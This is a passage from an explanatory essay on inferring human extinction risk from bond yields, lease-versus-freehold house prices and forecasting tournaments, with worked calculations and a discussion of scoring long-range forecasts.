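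The proposal also covers contracts that don't mention war. If war could cause the event, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving war unless its terms exclude that possibility. A contract on whether a tenth of humanity dies by 2040 would therefore face review. An exchange could avoid this by excluding deaths from war and terrorism, but the price then wouldn't reflect the risk from nuclear war or deliberately released pathogens. Such a contract could also be hard to settle if nobody knew whether a pandemic had started with an accident or an attack.

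The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 that will limit contracts related to war, terrorism and assassination, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The agency will still judge these contracts individually rather than ban them all, BTC-Echo's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror* reports. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and Senator Adam Schiff has said he will push Congress to overturn it, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*. The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, was the only serving member of its five-seat commission when it approved the rule, so new members could change how strictly it applies the public-interest test.

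## Evidence from outside a single price that narrows the range

An analyst can combine a price with other evidence to narrow the range of the extinction hazard, which neither bonds nor bets reveal on their own. The interest-rate formula relates the interest rate, r, to seven quantities: impatience, the extinction hazard, risk aversion, expected growth, its volatility, and the probability and size of survivable disasters. To work out the hazard from r, the analyst needs a separate source or an assumption for each of the other six. Dividing the hazard among five causes requires four more sources or assumptions.

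The other sources also have to be independent of the price. If an economist chose a value for impatience to make a model match interest rates, subtracting it from an interest rate only returns the hazard the economist assumed, which is usually zero. Expert opinion can have the same problem. *How Do Households Discount over Centuries?* (Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo, 2016) cites a survey of 200 academic experts on the discount rates governments should use. The experts who put more weight on market rates recommended higher discount rates.

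### Subtracting surveys from a yield

This example uses the 2.2% real yield on thirty-year UK government loans in June 2026. It assumes that a survey of forecasters puts growth at 1.5% a year and that another survey puts impatience at 0.5%. It also assumes that risk aversion is 2 and that a survivable disaster would cut consumption by a third and has a 1.7% chance of happening each year, which is Barro's figure. The standard errors in the table are illustrative, and a standard error of half a percentage point is optimistic for a thirty-year growth forecast.

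| Term | Estimate and standard error | Contribution to the hazard, in points | Error it adds, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yield | 2.2% ± 0.3 | +2.20 | 0.3 |
| Impatience | 0.5% ± 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.5 |
| Expected growth | 1.5% ± 0.5 | −3.00 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty about growth | σ = 2% | +0.08 | close to 0 |
| Survivable disasters | 1.7% ± 0.5 | +2.08 | 0.6 |
| **Extinction hazard** | | **+0.86** | **1.3** |

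If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% range for the hazard is therefore −1.7% to 3.4% a year. A hazard can't be negative, so the corresponding range for the chance of extinction within thirty years is zero to 64%.

Even a perfect growth forecast would leave the upper end of the range at a 53% risk within thirty years. To distinguish Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year from zero, the total error would have to be about 26 times smaller. The calculation also treats risk aversion as known. With a risk aversion of 3, the central estimate rises to 1.3% a year and the upper end to 79% within thirty years.

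Surveys of professional forecasters may also supply the wrong growth rate, because their forecasts may already allow for disasters, but the formula needs growth without disasters. A 1.7% yearly chance of losing a third of consumption lowers average growth by about 0.7 percentage points. If the 1.5% forecast included this, growth without disasters would be about 2.2%, and the estimated hazard would fall by 1.4 percentage points to below zero.

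Impatience is even harder to measure. An experimenter might ask whether someone would prefer £100 now or £110 in a year. A person who takes the £100 may be impatient, or may doubt that the experimenter will pay. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat this doubt as a source of discounting separate from pure time preference. The choice could also partly reflect fear of extinction. An analyst who subtracted this measure of impatience to estimate extinction risk would then remove part of the risk as well.

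### Flats with a hundred years left

Few bonds last longer than fifty years, but home prices in the UK and Singapore can be used to measure how much buyers value benefits much further in the future. A buyer can own a freehold, which lasts forever, or a leasehold, which returns to the freeholder after a fixed term. Leases often start at 99 or 999 years, and buyers pay for almost all of the remaining term upfront. The difference in price between a freehold flat and an otherwise identical leasehold flat is what buyers pay today for the use of the flat after the lease ends.

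Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimated this difference from almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013 and about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. In England and Wales, they compared flats that sold in the same small postcode area in the same month, and adjusted for size, age, condition, heating and other features.

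To turn the price gap into a discount rate, let D be this year's rent and n the discount rate on rents minus their growth rate. The freehold is worth D/n. A lease of T years is worth the same, less everything that comes after year T:

lease price = (D/n) × (1 − e^(−nT))

The gap, as a share of the freehold price, is therefore e^(−nT), and

**n = −ln(gap) / T**

A 12% gap at 100 years gives −ln(0.12)/100, or about 2.1% a year. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the middle of each range.

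| Years left on the lease | Discount to a freehold | Implied n, per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 80–99 | 16% | 2.0% |
| UK, 100–124 | 10% | 2.1% |
| UK, 125–149 | 8% | 1.8% |
| UK, 150–300 | 3% | 1.6% |
| UK, 700 or more | about 0 | |
| Singapore, 71–85 | 24% | 1.8% |
| Singapore, 96–100 | 11.8% | 2.2% |

These rates are surprisingly low compared with the average return on housing, which Giglio and colleagues estimate is at least 6.5% a year after inflation. They estimate that rents grow by about 0.7% a year. If buyers discounted every year's rent at 6.5%, a 100-year lease would cost only 0.3% less than a freehold. The actual gap is larger, so buyers must discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future.

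The 2.1% rate, n, includes the extinction hazard along with impatience, the growth term, compensation for the riskiness of rents, and the terms that lower interest rates. If the other parts add up to at least zero, a constant hazard can't exceed 2.1% a year, which would still allow an 88% chance of extinction within a century. As with bond yields, this ceiling fails if fear of survivable disasters outweighs the terms that raise the rate.

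A much higher constant hazard is hard to reconcile with the gap. If buyers believed in a hazard of 5% a year, the other parts would have to add up to −2.9%. Rent on the same flat would then have to matter about 18 times as much to people in a hundred years as it does now, which makes sense only if buyers expect their descendants to be far poorer.

A danger that comes soon and then passes would barely change the price gap between freeholds and leases. If a war next week had a 50% chance of ending humanity and no danger followed, the freehold and the lease would both lose half their value, so the gap would still be 12%. Leases therefore contain information about dangers that persist for a century, but very little about a single dangerous decade.

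### Do buyers really care about the year 2120?

The price gap could also arise because flats on short leases are worse in ways the data don't record, or because their contracts are more restrictive. Giglio and colleagues checked about 29,000 rental listings in London and found no systematic difference in rent between flats on short leases, long leases and freeholds. Since tenants would pay less for a worse flat, this is good evidence that the flats are similar. Leases of more than 700 years also cost about the same as freeholds, so buyers don't seem to pay extra merely for the word "freehold".

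But Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, could only partly replicate the UK results with public records for the same period. They found the same basic relationship between lease length and price, though it disappeared when they compared flats in the same building or controlled for the lease's original length. In the earlier study, controlling for original length only reduced the discount on leases of 80 to 99 years from 16% to 13%.

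Original and remaining lease length are closely related, so holding one fixed leaves little variation to measure the effect of the other. The relationship may have vanished because too few useful comparisons remained, or because it was never about lease length. If the gap at 100 years is close to the 0.3% that ordinary housing returns imply, the ceiling on a constant hazard rises from 2.1% to 5.8% a year.

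In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025) study flats whose owners extended the lease, usually by 90 years or more, which avoids comparing price levels across flats. They measure how much each flat's price grew between a sale before the extension and a sale after it, and compare this with the growth for similar flats whose leases stayed the same. From more than 130,000 extensions, they estimate that n was about 5.2% from 2000 to 2006 and fell to 2.7% in 2024. They found no sign that owners who extended were more likely to renovate, which could have biased the comparison.

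The fall does not support the idea that flat buyers have become more afraid of a permanent extinction hazard. However, Bäcker-Peral and colleagues think safe long-term interest rates fell over the same period, and a large enough fall for other reasons could hide a higher hazard. The fall also provides almost no evidence about extinction risk from AI in the next few years. For a flat with 80 years left on its lease and an n of 2.7%, a 90-year extension raises the price by 11.9%. Adding a 20% chance that humanity ends in five years, with no danger afterwards, reduces that increase to 11.5%. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would then estimate n at 2.74% instead of 2.70%.

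Other lease studies give different estimates of the rate. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used sales from before 1993, when UK leaseholders gained the right to an extension, and found a net rate of around 3% at 100 years. This corresponds to a price gap of about 5% instead of 12%. Fesselmeyer and colleagues studied new private apartments in Singapore and found that leases with 825 to 986 years left sell for 4% to 6% less than freeholds. Giglio and colleagues had found no such difference there, but they compared homes within much smaller areas, where lease lengths vary little, and included older homes.

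Taken literally, a 5% price gap between a 900-year lease and a freehold would mean that buyers believe in a constant hazard of at most 0.33% a year, provided the rest of the discount rate isn't negative. But people buying an apartment probably don't think about whether anybody will live there in the year 2900. A mild preference for permanent ownership, or an expectation that a freehold will be easier to resell, would produce the same gap. The gap is also small enough to come from unmeasured differences between apartments.

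### When nobody knows the hazard

Fesselmeyer and colleagues estimate that Singapore buyers discount the next ten years at about 4% a year, the hundredth year at 3%, and years 400 to 500 at about 0.5%. One would expect such a decline if people were unsure how large the extinction hazard is.

Suppose investors think the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, and that whichever it is will last forever. Its average is 1.05%. The chance of surviving T years is the average of the two survival probabilities:

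S(T) = ½e^(−0.001T) + ½e^(−0.02T)

The single constant hazard that gives the same chance of survival is −ln S(T)/T, and it falls as T grows.

| Horizon | Chance of survival | Equivalent constant hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.96% | 1.05% |
| 30 years | 76% | 0.92% |
| 100 years | 52% | 0.65% |
| 300 years | 37% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 years | 18% | 0.17% |

If the hazard is 2% a year, humanity probably won't last three hundred years, so in almost all the futures where anyone collects a distant payment, the hazard was low. Even at 100 years, the hazard was low in 87% of the futures where humanity survives. The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same reasoning to disagreement about discount rates in general, and concluded that governments should use lower rates for more distant costs and benefits.

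The biologist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used it to explain why people in experiments discount short delays more steeply than long ones. A reward might disappear while they wait, at a constant rate that they don't know. If that rate has an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging over it gives

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

where λ runs over all positive hazards. For extinction with a mean hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 1 in 11. With a known hazard of 1% it would be about 1 in 22,000. An analyst who converts a mean hazard into a long-term probability as if it were certain will therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

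A falling discount rate could have causes other than uncertainty about extinction, however. Investors might be unsure about long-run growth, which also lowers distant rates. They might know the hazard and expect it to fall. In some economic models, growth picks up after a disaster, so distant rents are safer than near ones and investors require less compensation for risk. People might also be more patient about the distant future, as in present bias.

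Inferring the extinction hazard from the shape of the discount curve alone would be misleading. For example, Giglio and colleagues found that the discount factor e^(−ρt)/(1 + κt), with ρ = 1.42% and κ = 12%, matches both the lease prices and the average return on housing in their data. The factor 1/(1 + κt) has the same form as Sozou's formula. If it reflected an uncertain extinction hazard, buyers would expect an 11% chance of extinction in the coming year and a 92% chance within a century. Giglio and colleagues say that ρ and κ are only a convenient description of the data.

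### Asking people about each cause

Forecasters can say which danger they fear, information that no price provides. The largest attempt to ask them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to a year or so ahead. They discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another.

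*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

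| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought AI was several times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. They gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered ones 0.8%. A government that wants to prevent mass deaths might therefore set different priorities from one that wants to prevent extinction.

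Unlike the hazards in the interest-rate formula, these medians need not add up to the total. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids sum to 8%, while their median for all causes is 9%. Among the experts, AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists the risk from nuclear weapons, so adding their figures would mix the opinions of different people. Specialists may also have chosen their field because they already thought the danger was large.

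The experts' estimate of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.08% a year, and the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is about 0.013% a year. Although the first is six times the second, the difference in a bond yield would be less than 0.07 percentage points. That is too small to detect with the subtraction exercise, which had an error of 1.3 points. In principle, forecasts can narrow the range far more than better economic data can, if there is reason to trust them.

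Individual forecasts varied enormously, with the middle 90% for extinction from AI ranging from below one in a million to about 37%. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, in which experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Most people would survive such an event, so the result doesn't update the extinction figures. The survey also covers only AI, so it can't change how AI ranks against other causes.

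Unlike the total hazard, the 2026 survey can help estimate how much danger faster AI progress adds. Forecasters answered many of its questions on the assumption that AI would progress at a particular speed. If they gave a 10% chance of some harm after rapid progress and 4% after slow progress, the difference would be a rough estimate of the added danger. It would be rough because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as having more competition between companies or countries.

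### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy with a scoring rule. One common rule penalises a forecast f by f² if the event doesn't happen and by (1 − f)² if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 10% gets the lowest expected penalty by answering 10%. But after extinction nobody would be left to impose the second penalty. Only the f² penalty could ever be imposed, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by answering zero, whatever they believe.

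One substitute is to score people on questions that resolve sooner and then trust the most accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked at 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their record gives no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 6% to the superforecasters' 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes using further questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risks. But skill at predicting the number of disease outbreaks by 2030 might not carry over to predicting something that has never happened.

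Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers divide participants into two groups that can't communicate, and score each person by how close their answer is to the other group's median. If both groups are careful and have the same evidence, the best guess at the other group's median may be the estimate that the evidence supports. The organisers can score everyone as soon as all the answers are in.

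Forecasters who are scored on predicting other people's answers earn nothing for being right when others are wrong. Suppose every participant privately thinks the chance of extinction is 10% but expects the others to say 2%. They will all answer 2% and receive perfect scores. Someone with good evidence that the danger is 20% would also do best to answer 2%, unless the other group had the same evidence. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own estimates as well as predicting other people's. Readers can compare the two, but they can check only the predictions about other people.
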